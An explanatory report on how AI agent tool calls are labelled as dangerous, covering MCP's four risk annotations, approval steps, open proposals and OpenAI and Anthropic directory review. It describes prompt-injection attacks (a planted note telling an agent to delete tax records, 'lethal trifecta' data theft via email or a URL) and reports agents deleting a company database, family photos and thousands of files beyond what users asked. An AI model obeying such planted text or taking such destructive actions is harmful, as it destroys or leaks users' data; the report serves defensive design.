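# Who decides which AI agent tools count as dangerous, and how those lists form

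## How an agent's tool call is labelled, approved or stopped

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software by calling tools. A tool is a function that software runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, deleting a file or moving money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by what they do. Based on downloads, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

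Some tool calls do little harm when they go wrong, but others can wipe out a database or send a confidential document to a stranger. Somebody therefore has to decide which calls may run unattended, which need a person's approval and which the software should refuse. Today that decision is split among programmers who write tools, reviewers of tool catalogues, makers of agent software, model developers, employers and users, who each decide part of it at different times and with different information.

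### The path of one call

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up some old files. The agent reaches the files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. MCP divides the work between a host and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The server offers the tools, including one called `delete_file`, and carries out the calls.

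The host first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a specification of the arguments the tool accepts, and usually a description. It may also return annotations, labels that describe the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. The host passes the list to the model with the user's request, and the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments.

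At this point no file has changed. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only produces a structured request, and other code has to run the operation and return the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour for its own models. If the host forwards the proposal, it sends the server a short message. With the values of this example filled in, the core of the format that Model Context Protocol (2026) documents for its July revision is:

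```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "reports/2019/draft.docx"}}}
```

The server deletes the file and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model then either proposes another call or finishes.

This path has two possible approval steps, points at which the call waits until a person allows or refuses it. The host can hold the call before forwarding it and show a dialog listing what the agent is about to delete. The server can also ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, note two weaknesses: the server cannot see whether the host has already asked, and some hosts cannot relay the server's question. A server that cannot get an answer may refuse to act (fail closed) or go ahead anyway (fail open), and the protocol leaves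 that choice to the server's developer.

The Model Context Protocol specification says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, and that the host should show the user the arguments first. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. An approval step therefore exists only where somebody has built one and left it switched on, and default settings vary widely.

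An agent can also make a tool call the user didn't request because of a prompt injection, which is text in content the agent reads that it then obeys as an instruction. Yao and colleagues had an agent list a user's notes and delete one titled "old draft". The tool that lists notes returned the titles, followed by a planted sentence telling the agent to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers tried five inexpensive models in four software kits for building agents, none of which asks for approval by default. One model never deleted the tax records. The other four did so in 479 of 960 runs. In one version of the test, the delete tool had an accurate "destructive" label but no other protection, and all 180 deletions the models attempted went through.

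### Who can classify the call

The programmer who writes a server chooses the labels for a tool such as `delete_file`, and decides whether it will ask before acting, long before any user needs it. Programmers know what their code does, but they know little about the situation in which it will run, because the Model Context Protocol deliberately keeps a server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. They may also be careless or dishonest, so the protocol requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

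Some servers reach users through a directory, a catalogue of tools that a company maintains for its own AI application. A reviewer can check the labels before the server appears there, but that check can go out of date because MCP allows a server to change its list of tools later.

The model's developer influences whether the model proposes the deletion at all. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code stopped itself, 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation. This is useful, but it doesn't hold a call back when the model errs. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, recounts how an agent at the car rental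 software company PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder looked on. The agent's standing instructions barred destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover databases. It was also only an instruction to the model, and no mechanism made the call wait.

The host's maker has a stronger position, because every call passes through the host with its arguments filled in. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, for example, lets internal tools such as memory retrieval run without approval but requires consent each time a tool reaches beyond the agent's own environment. It counts file operations as external, so reading a file requires the same permission as deleting it.

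An organisation that deploys agents can add its own policy to the host's. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol suggest that a company could feed tool labels into software that enforces rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". Other organisations may prefer to grade the agent as a whole. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places a hypothetical tool-using agent in the "high risk" tier, mainly because the agent reaches many systems and data can leave through several routes. An organisation can use such a grade to decide how closely to supervise the agent, but not whether a particular `delete_file` call should run.

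The user decides last, and can allow the call, refuse it or turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That seems reasonable for editing code, where a bad change can be undone, but an interruption usually comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

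### What "dangerous" can refer to

These parties may disagree about `delete_file` because they have different dangers in mind. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre brought together about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agent tools. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, they came up with seven approaches and did not settle on one. Five properties matter most for deciding whether a call may run.

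**Irreversibility** is the most familiar criterion. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses it to order twelve classes of action, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample could not be undone. Whether an action is reversible depends on the environment as well as the tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) counts `delete_file` as irreversible in one test environment because the cloud drive there has no restore function. In a less clear-cut case from outside the laboratory, the investor Nick Davidov alleged that Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photos after he asked it, in February 2026, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary files (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*). The deletion bypassed the computer's Trash and ordinary recovery tools failed, as NDTV's *I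 Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported, but Apple's support staff helped him restore the photos from iCloud.

**Reach** is whether a tool call affects only the user's own things or extends to other people and outside systems. **Sensitivity** concerns the data involved, such as medical records or passwords.

**Authority** is the power a tool uses to do its work, and two tools can use different amounts of it to get the same result. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) draws on 544 test scenarios in which an agent can choose among six tools that would each complete the task. Three are ordinary, and the other three use far more power than the task needs, for example by writing straight to an employee database or by using master credentials to update every company directory.

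**Scale** is how much a call or series of calls affects. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim, since deleted from Reddit, that Claude Code removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 470 files a second, anyone watching would have no time to react.

A tool can be risky even if it changes nothing. Fetching a patient's medical record leaves the record unaltered, but if the wrong person reads it, the disclosure can't be undone. A test for irreversible changes would miss this risk. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, retrieving patient records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications, which does change things, averaged 3.6.

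An agent might insert a false sentence into a public web page. An editor can quickly restore the page, but thousands of people may already have read it. Owiredu-Ashley's scale, which grades the harm done by agents under attack, puts any effect on other people or shared material at level 4 or above, even if it is reversible. It puts permanently deleting the user's own file at level 3. The five-level scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) would probably reverse that order, since it places irreversible actions at level 4 and minor reversible ones at level 2. Both scales are sensible, but the first gives priority to effects beyond the user and the second to reversibility. An approval rule based on one would therefore allow calls that a rule based on the other would stop.

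Another difficulty is that some dangers arise only when an agent combines tools. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of a tool that searches emails. An attacker could use it to steal data if the same agent also reads untrusted web pages, which may contain a prompt injection, and can send data out.

### Tools, commands and kinds of action

Once a party has decided what counts as dangerous, it has to record that decision in a form software can apply. The simplest form is a label on the tool, which is easy to attach and read but stays the same for every call. For example, `delete_file` is labelled "destructive" whether it removes an empty temporary file or a folder of signed contracts.

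A rule can instead be based on the command or its arguments. It might let `delete_file` run inside a temporary folder and require approval everywhere else. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades risk by the call instead of the tool's name, so a bulk deletion with a filter can receive a lower grade than one without. Such rules are more precise than labels, but they catch only what the people who wrote them thought of. In the case of the family photos, Futurism quotes the agent as saying that its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder it thought was empty. (`rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking.) If that is right, the agent never called a tool named `delete_file`, and a label on such a tool would have made no difference. A rule against `rm -rf` would have helped only if it checked the contents of the script as well as the command that started it.

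The broadest form is a rule about a kind of action, such as "ask before permanently deleting a user's files". It applies whether the agent uses a dedicated tool, a typed command or a mouse click. But a person or another model must judge whether each call is a permanent deletion, and that judgment can be wrong.

### Coverage and coherence

Two measures help in judging any list or rule of this kind. Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that it catches:

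coverage = dangerous actions caught ÷ all dangerous actions

Yao and colleagues, for example, counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then wrote a program to find such tools, relying largely on verbs in their names, such as "delete" or "send", and partly on labels and descriptions. To check the program, they had two AI models list every tool in 40 collections of server code. The program had flagged 54 of 319 destructive tools, or 17%. It had not detected about half of the remaining tools at all, so it never checked whether they were destructive.

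A rule that stops every call has perfect coverage but is useless, so the number of harmless calls a rule interrupts matters too. Coverage also depends on who decides which tools count as destructive and so belong in the denominator. Two people rechecked 60 of the labelled tools. In every clear disagreement about destructiveness, the AI models had called an action, such as renaming a project, destructive, while the people thought it reversible or harmless. By the human standard, about 12% of the tools counted as destructive would no longer count.

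Coherence is the degree to which different classifiers give the same action the same label. In the same study two AI models from different companies agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Yao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on roughly 63% of tools. The two models also worked from the same written guide. Server authors, host makers and users share no such guide, so they would probably agree less.

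High coherence does not guarantee good coverage. Owiredu-Ashley had three models from three companies grade the severity of agents' actions, and their grades agreed very closely (0.91 on a related statistic, where 1 is perfect). Yet all three underrated every case in which one harmful action led to a worse one, such as sending a document to an outsider and then deleting the original. Disagreement is sometimes useful. If a server's author leaves `delete_file` unlabelled but the host's maker requires approval for it, the two classifications conflict, and the user can still refuse the call.

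## The four risk labels in the Model Context Protocol

The author of an MCP server can set four risk labels. Each is an optional yes-or-no field with a default that the host should assume if the author leaves it out. The definitions below come from the protocol's published schema, which formally describes its messages. The last column gives one use that the maintainers suggest for each label.

| Label | Meaning if true | Default | What a host can do with it |
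|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the approval step |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true | If true, warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities; if false, its domain is closed | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

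`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that are not read-only. Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For example, deleting the same file twice leaves the disk as it was after the first deletion. Flipping a switch a second time undoes the first flip, so olaservo (2026) marked toggles as non-idempotent when labelling the tools of a demonstration server.

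The definition of "destructive" separates tools that delete or overwrite from tools that only add, regardless of whether anyone can undo the result. Sending an email only adds a message, so a tool's author could honestly label `send_email` as non-destructive even though nobody can take the email back. Yao and colleagues, whose definition included sending messages, would call the same tool destructive. A cautious author would probably label a tool that moves files to the bin as destructive, even though the user can restore them.

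`openWorldHint` is vaguer. The schema's examples are web search for an open world and a memory tool for a closed one, but many tools fall somewhere between. One developer might label a company's document search closed because it stays on the company network, while another might label it open because it goes beyond the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that the meaning depends on where the server runs, and advise hosts to treat anything external as a possible source of untrusted content.

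### From labels to an approval decision

Suppose a server offers two tools. `list_files` shows the names of the files in a folder, and its author has left it unlabelled. `create_folder` has all four labels:

```
{"name": "create_folder",
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false,
                 "destructiveHint": false,
                 "idempotentHint": true,
                 "openWorldHint": false}}
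```

Suppose also that the host has a simple policy: it runs tools that only read or only add things, and asks the user about the rest. (MCP leaves this policy to the host's maker.)

When the model proposes a call to `list_files`, which has no labels, the host applies the defaults. It must then treat the tool as one that may change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The host therefore prompts the user for approval, although the tool only reads a list of file names.

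For `create_folder`, if the host doesn't trust the server, it should ignore all four labels and ask the user, as it did for `list_files`. If it does trust the server, it runs the call, because the labels mark the tool as one that makes changes only by adding something. The closed-world label means the result is unlikely to contain a stranger's text. The idempotent label doesn't affect the approval, but it lets the host retry the call if the connection drops.

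Another host could handle the same labels differently. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation of every tool not marked read-only. It would therefore ask about `create_folder` too.

The defaults make omitting a label fairly harmless, because the host only asks the user an unnecessary question. A false `readOnlyHint: true` is more serious, since it could lead to the user losing files. The defaults help only in hosts that apply them, and the maintainers concede that hosts vary in how strictly they do so.

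### How the set was chosen

The labels entered the protocol in its revision of 26 March 2025. Dumbris traces them to pull request 185 in the specification's public repository, written by Basil Hosmer of Anthropic. (A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it takes effect.)

During the review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (The client is the part of the host that talks to a server.) Users most need a description of a tool when they know little about the server, which is also when they have least reason to believe the description. A malicious author can attach `readOnlyHint: true` to a tool that wipes a disk, and nothing in the protocol will detect that the label is false.

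Hosmer went further, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe how the tool operates.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the result as a compromise in which every label is only a hint. Hosts must distrust hints by default, but they may rely on labels from a server they have reason to trust. The schema's wording, that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, is closer to Hosmer's position.

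According to the maintainers, most hosts treat every server the user has installed as trusted. Installing a stranger's server therefore also makes the host treat its risk labels as trusted, and the user probably doesn't know the labels exist.

Under the March 2025 revision, in the copy hosted by Glama (2025), hosts also "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Read strictly, this rule means a host cannot use `readOnlyHint` to skip approval, unless a user's general consent to a tool also covers later calls.

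The labels are most useful where the same organisation controls both the server and the host. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe its own labels and can write rules that depend on them. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy concludes that labels help honest authors and hosts produce better approval dialogs, but that protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can access). This is right about what the labels can guarantee, but skipping an approval step because of a label is still a security decision, and if the label is wrong, the user loses a safeguard.

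The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of labels small. When someone proposed a `taskHint` label for tools that run long tasks, the maintainers put that information elsewhere in the tool's definition because it did not describe risky behaviour.

The large revision of July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands by itself, but it did not change the four labels. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists no change to them, and Model Context Protocol's draft schema from that spring has the same four with the same defaults. The revision does affect the labels indirectly, because servers must now state how long a host may reuse a stored list of tools. A host that doesn't subscribe to notices of changes could therefore act on an old label for a while after the author has corrected it.

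### Three harmless-looking tools in one session

Each label describes a single tool, but some of the worst risks come from combining tools. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can direct the agent to read the private data and send it out.

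Dumbris gives the example of a database reader, a web scraper and an email sender. Their authors could reasonably label them like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open world | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `query_customers` | yes | – | no | Private data |
| `fetch_page` | yes | – | yes | Untrusted content |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes | A way out |

Suppose a salesperson asks the agent to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague. The page contains hidden instructions to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address. The agent fetches the page, queries the database and emails the list to that address. The host from the earlier example, which requires approval only for destructive tools, would let all three calls run even though every label was accurate.

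A stricter host that requires approval for every tool that isn't read-only would pause before sending the email. That helps, but the salesperson was expecting to approve an email and would notice the theft only by checking the recipient and the text. The attacker may not need the email tool. The planted text could tell the agent to fetch a page on the attacker's site with customers' names in the web address, which would send the names to the attacker. Both tools would then be read-only, so even the stricter host wouldn't ask for approval.

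Researchers have demonstrated such an attack by combining a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP server that reads the calendar, and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The Model Context Protocol maintainers, who cite the demonstration, regard the code tool as the crucial part. A single planted instruction can make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the host. MCP makes it easier to combine tools, and users routinely connect tools from several servers in one session.

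No fixed label on a tool can therefore be right for every session. A server's author can't know which other tools the user has connected, so the host has to keep track. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested that once a session has taken in untrusted content, the host could either block any action that might send data out or ask a person first.

The current labels support only a crude version of that rule. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` is true both for a tool that brings in text from strangers and for a tool that sends data to them, which are different risks. A host applying the rule to the three tools above would have to guess from their names and descriptions which one handles customer records.

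### What the open proposals would add

Developers who want to change the protocol write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Seven SEPs relate to the labels, although some would add something other than a label. The descriptions in the last four rows of the table are based on the proposals' names.

| Proposal | What it would add | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Labels for the sensitivity and trustworthiness of data | Draft (April 2026) |
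| SEP-1984 | A broader set of tool labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft (April 2026) |
| SEP-1862 | A way to request labels for one particular call | Draft (April 2026) |
| SEP-2417 | A tool's preferences about models | Draft (April 2026) |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint`, for tools whose output may be unsafe | Proposal (March 2026) |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint`, for secrets | Proposal (March 2026) |
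| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint`, for something the author regards as trusted | Proposal (March 2026) |

Unlike a proposal, a draft already has a sponsor who guides it through the process. In late November 2026, none of the seven appeared in Model Context Protocol's index, which then listed only accepted and final SEPs. The three without sponsors may no longer be open, because under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an unsponsored SEP is closed as dormant after six months.

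SEP-1862 deals with tools that do several jobs. Its author, Sam Morrow of GitHub, who posts as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, gives the example of a tool called `manage_files` that can read files as well as delete them. Its label has to cover the worst case, so the host asks for approval even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the host would first send the server the intended arguments:

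```
{"method": "tools/resolve",
 "params": {"name": "manage_files",
            "arguments": {"action": "read"}}}
```

The server would reply with labels for that call alone, here read-only and non-destructive, and the host could let it through. A delete action would still be labeled destructive. This would add an exchange before the call, though a host that wasn't going to ask the user anyway could skip it. Until something like this exists, gyorgy advises authors to split such a tool into separate tools for reading, listing and removing, so that each can have an accurate fixed label.

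SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, targets the lethal trifecta more directly. It would let a server label the data it returns as, for example, private, highly sensitive or showing signs of malicious activity. These labels would follow the data through the session. According to Dumbris, the session's sensitivity could rise but never fall. In the salesperson's case, the customer records would arrive marked as private, and the host could refuse to send an email to an outside address. A likely drawback is that restrictions would build up over a long session. An agent that read one medical record in the morning might still need approval for routine emails in the afternoon.

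A developer at Microsoft, kapil8811, has written a trial version in the pull request *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a mock clinic whose server has eight labelled tools, and a demonstration of stopping a leak between several agents. Its labels also cover where data comes from and goes to, and how severe a tool's outcome could be. Testing against made-up scenarios shows that software can pass the labels along and enforce rules based on them, but not whether thousands of independent authors would fill in the labels correctly.

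Both proposals also leave the trust problem unsolved, as gyorgy points out. An author willing to put a false label in the list of tools can just as easily return a false answer to `tools/resolve` or mark stolen data as harmless.

### Who can change the list

Anyone can write a SEP, but the Core Maintainers, the small group that runs the protocol, decide whether to accept it. Before they decide, the author has to find a sponsor, build consensus and record dissenting opinions. Model Context Protocol's *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (2025) records that the maintainers approved one change to this process by eight votes to none in a poll on the chat service Discord. An accepted SEP becomes final once someone completes a working implementation.

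The early history of SEP-1862 suggests that maintainers' time is a bottleneck. Morrow opened it on 21 November 2025, struggled to work out who might sponsor it, and announced a sponsor on 29 January 2026. It became a draft on 4 February. The sponsor later went 18 days without activity, according to an automated message. The only substantive criticisms in that part of the discussion concerned details, such as what a host should do if the server's reply changes which arguments the tool accepts.

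A Tool Annotations Interest Group now considers the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, gives the group an advisory role. It collects use cases and makes recommendations, but binding changes still go through the SEP process. Morrow and Reichel, who wrote SEP-1913, are the group's facilitators and so lead the discussion of their own proposal. Three of the eight members listed work for GitHub, two for Microsoft, and one each for OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Most come from companies that make hosts or servers, which gives them practical knowledge of both, but no member is there to represent the people who will see the approval dialogs.

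In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers offered the group five tentative questions to ask about any new label:

1. What would a host do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful even if the host doesn't trust the server?
3. Could authors use `_meta` instead, a field in which anyone can already put their own data?
4. Does it help a host reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint or a contract? If its value depends on its being true, it belongs in software that can enforce it.

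The first question comes from the maintainer Jonathan Hefner, who could not see how the labels in an early draft of what became SEP-1984 would change a host's behavior. It is a good filter, since a label that changes no decision only gives authors more to fill in. The fifth is harder to apply consistently. `readOnlyHint`, the most useful of the existing labels, is mainly used to skip an approval step, which is safe only if the label is true. By that standard it looks more like a contract than a hint, and it might not be accepted if somebody proposed it today.

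Changing the labels does not seem to be a high priority for the maintainers. In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026, *The New MCP Roadmap*) listed five priority areas, none named after tool labels, although "Improved primitives" could include them because tools are one of the protocol's basic elements. In November, the same two maintainers announced two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*), so a proposal that misses one release will wait roughly six months for the next.

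### A small vocabulary or a rich one

The charter leaves open whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a larger set that people can extend. The maintainers describe an underlying split among users. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see approval steps as friction and rely on sandboxes. Large organisations want more labels than exist today so they can write detailed rules.

One argument for keeping the set of labels small is that many tool authors don't fill in the four they already have. Dumbris describes a circle in which authors skip labels because most hosts ignore them, and hosts ignore labels because most servers lack them. Asking for ten labels instead of four is unlikely to break that circle. More labels would also give two authors more ways to describe the same tool differently, as already happens with `openWorldHint`. Mistakes would be slow to fix, because since July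 2026 the protocol's makers have had to keep a feature for at least twelve months after deciding to retire it.

Any new label would also need a default for tools that omit it. Suppose MCP added a label for tools that handle sensitive data. If hosts had to assume "sensitive" whenever the label was missing, every existing tool would immediately become suspect and users would face many more questions. If hosts assumed "not sensitive", a dangerous tool would look safe whenever its author forgot the label, which the present defaults avoid.

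The argument for adding labels is that the current four leave out information a host needs, such as whether a tool handles private data or whether a user can undo what it does. GitHub and OpenAI proposed SEP-1913 because they had found gaps while running MCP in their own products, which is better evidence of need than a design exercise would be. In a March 2026 discussion, developers suggested three narrower additions: `sensitiveHint` for private data, `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` to distinguish moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently. Dumbris, whose article also promotes a product that enforces rules based on labels, expected the first two to reach a future revision, but the July 2026 revision contained neither.

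These narrow additions seem easier to defend than a comprehensive scheme. With `sensitiveHint` and `egressHint`, a host could recognise the salesperson's session as dangerous before the email went out, and `reversibleHint` would correct the odd result that sending an email can count as less destructive than moving a file to the bin. Server authors can already try these labels in the `_meta` field, but hosts ignore fields they don't support, so this works mainly for organisations that control both the server and the host. A company that runs a directory can instead keep the protocol's four labels and impose stricter definitions on the servers it lists.

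## Directory review at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI runs a directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, where developers publish plugins, which are packages that may contain an MCP server. Anthropic runs one for Claude and calls the listed servers connectors. To be listed in either directory, developers must fill in labels that are optional in MCP.

Many tool authors leave out the labels when no one requires them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools collected on 27 July 2026 from servers in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue separate from both companies' directories. Of these tools, 26% had no labels. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had filled in all four labels on every one, mostly from the same template. Among the remaining tools, 47% had no labels.

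### What a submission involves

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require an explicit true or false for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool. Anthropic asks for a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` for tools that only read or `destructiveHint: true` for tools that "modify or delete data". Neither company requires `idempotentHint`.

OpenAI lets developers publish only under a personal or business name that it has verified, so a submission starts with an identity check. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the developer then enters the server's address and selects "Scan Tools", which copies the tools' names, descriptions, argument specifications and labels into a draft. The developer can't override the labels on the form, for example by describing a tool as "functionally read-only" when the server marks it as not read-only. To change a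 label, the developer has to correct the server and scan again. The form also asks for a privacy policy and for test prompts with the expected responses. If the tools need a login, reviewers must be able to use a demo account without further set-up.

OpenAI then "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a person won't necessarily look at every plugin. Its review requirements still call for developers to justify each label in writing, but its guidelines no longer do. Reviewers can compare a written justification with the tool's behaviour, so dropping it probably makes OpenAI rely more on the automated check.

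Anthropic's portal has ten steps. After the developer connects the server, Anthropic sorts its tools into read-only and write groups by label and flags any tool without a title or label. The developer describes the connector's purpose, states who owns the underlying service and whether the connector handles personal health data, and confirms that they have run every tool. The developer then makes seven policy acknowledgments. Software scans the submission, and by default Anthropic lists the server as a "Community" connector.

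Some connectors go on to "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. Anthropic picks these connectors automatically, by how useful they seem to Claude users, so people are less likely to test a dangerous connector with few users than a popular one that only reads weather data.

If OpenAI rejects a plugin, the developer can fix it and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. Developers can also appeal when the automated review flags a label. Anthropic shows reviewers' feedback in the portal and gives an email address for escalations.

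### What the label changes for the user

Anthropic tells developers that Claude can run tools labeled read-only without asking the user to confirm each call, but that it always prompts the user before running tools labeled destructive. A server's author can therefore remove an approval step for every user of a connector by setting one label.

"Always" is too strong, though. Anthropic's training material for organisations describes three settings for a connector's write and delete tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The developer Hartherz writes in *Claude*, a short set-up guide, that tools set to "Needs approval" can still run in Auto Mode. Anthropic's review criteria also don't explain what happens with a tool that is neither read-only nor destructive, such as one that creates an empty folder.

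OpenAI is less specific. It tells developers that labels "inform client safeguards" and don't replace a person's confirmation of irreversible operations. Developers can't tell from this which label makes ChatGPT ask for confirmation.

### Five tools under three definitions

The Model Context Protocol uses "modify" only to distinguish writing from reading, and then separates destructive changes from additive ones. Anthropic includes "modify" in its definition of a destructive tool. Read literally, this definition leaves very little room for tools that write without being destructive, because adding to something usually modifies it.

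The protocol treats additive changes as non-destructive, but OpenAI does so only if their effects are also reversible. Its examples of destructive effects include deleting, overwriting, cancelling, revoking access and sending something irreversibly. It warns that being able to undo an action "does not, by itself" justify a non-destructive label.

The table applies each text to five ordinary tools. "Yes" means that the wording calls for `destructiveHint: true`.

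| Tool | Model Context Protocol | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | No: it only reads | No: it only reads | No: it only reads | Same |
| Append a line to a document | No: it only adds | No: additive and reversible | Yes: it modifies the document | **Diverges** |
| Edit a contact | Yes: it replaces old details | Yes: it overwrites | Yes: it modifies data | Same |
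| Send an email | No: it only adds a message | Yes: an irreversible send | Unclear: it changes no existing data | **Diverges** |
| Archive a message | Unclear: it neither adds nor destroys | Unclear: its two pages differ | Yes, if moving a message modifies it | **Left open** |

The two directories have conflicting rules for a tool that only appends a line. OpenAI's review requirements tell developers to set the destructive label to false for anything that can't cause an irreversible outcome, while Anthropic's wording calls for true because appending a line can count as a way to "modify" data. The label is set on the server, so a developer who wants to be in both directories would normally send the same one to both companies. Anthropic's reviewers may well read "modify" less strictly. If they don't, Claude will ask for permission each time an agent adds an item to a shopping list.

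The protocol allows a tool that sends email to be labeled non-destructive, and nothing in Anthropic's definition clearly contradicts that label, so the tool might send a message without asking the user to confirm. OpenAI's rule is better in this case because a message to the wrong person can do more harm than a deleted draft.

OpenAI's guidelines and its review requirements differ on how to label a tool that archives messages. The guidelines permit the non-destructive label "only for additive writes", and archiving a message adds nothing. The destructive label doesn't fit either, because archiving is neither destructive nor irreversible. Under the review requirements, the tool is non-destructive because the user can move the message back.

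Some definitions of "read-only", read literally, would exclude even web search, the easy case. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which documents the protocol's official software kit for the C# programming language, describes read-only tools as ones that don't create, update or delete data "in any system". OpenAI's review requirements count writing logs as a change. Most online services log the requests they receive, so hardly any of their tools would qualify. OpenAI can't mean this, since its guidelines give web search as an example of a read-only tool.

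### The dispute over "open world"

The sales software company Outreach sets `openWorldHint: true` on all its tools because, according to its *Tool Annotations*, they reach Outreach's own backend and so none works in a closed local environment. OpenAI's guidelines reject this reasoning: "Connectivity alone does not determine this value." The value depends on whether the tool deals with public or open-ended entities, such as web pages or arbitrary recipients. A tool that stays within a private account, workspace or catalogue may be labelled false even if another company hosts the service.

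Developers on OpenAI's own forum have received other answers. In ManuelDario's thread, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a reply signed Mark G. advised setting the open-world label to true whenever a tool connects to anything outside the local sandbox, including an external API (an interface through which programs use another company's service). Outreach reads the label the same way. In another thread, a respondent who wrote as part of the review effort agreed that the label "isn't super well-defined" and suggested a third test, whether the tool has effects that someone other than the user can see. Under that test, sending a Slack message would be open-world, but updating the user's own daily digest would not. Web search would not be open-world either, although it is a standard example of an open world for both OpenAI and the protocol.

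Under Outreach's interpretation, every tool on a remote server gets the same label, so the label gives a host no information. OpenAI's version is more informative but has a serious gap. A tool that only reads mail could be labelled closed-world because a mailbox is a private account, even though anyone can send that mailbox a prompt injection. A host that checks only open-world output for planted instructions would then skip the inbox, one of the most likely places to find them.

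### What neither directory will list

Both companies exclude some tools from their directories, however the tools are labeled. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or carries out financial transactions for users, unless the company gives written permission. OpenAI bars money and cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades. It allows plugins to sell physical goods, but the customer normally has to complete the purchase on the seller's own site.

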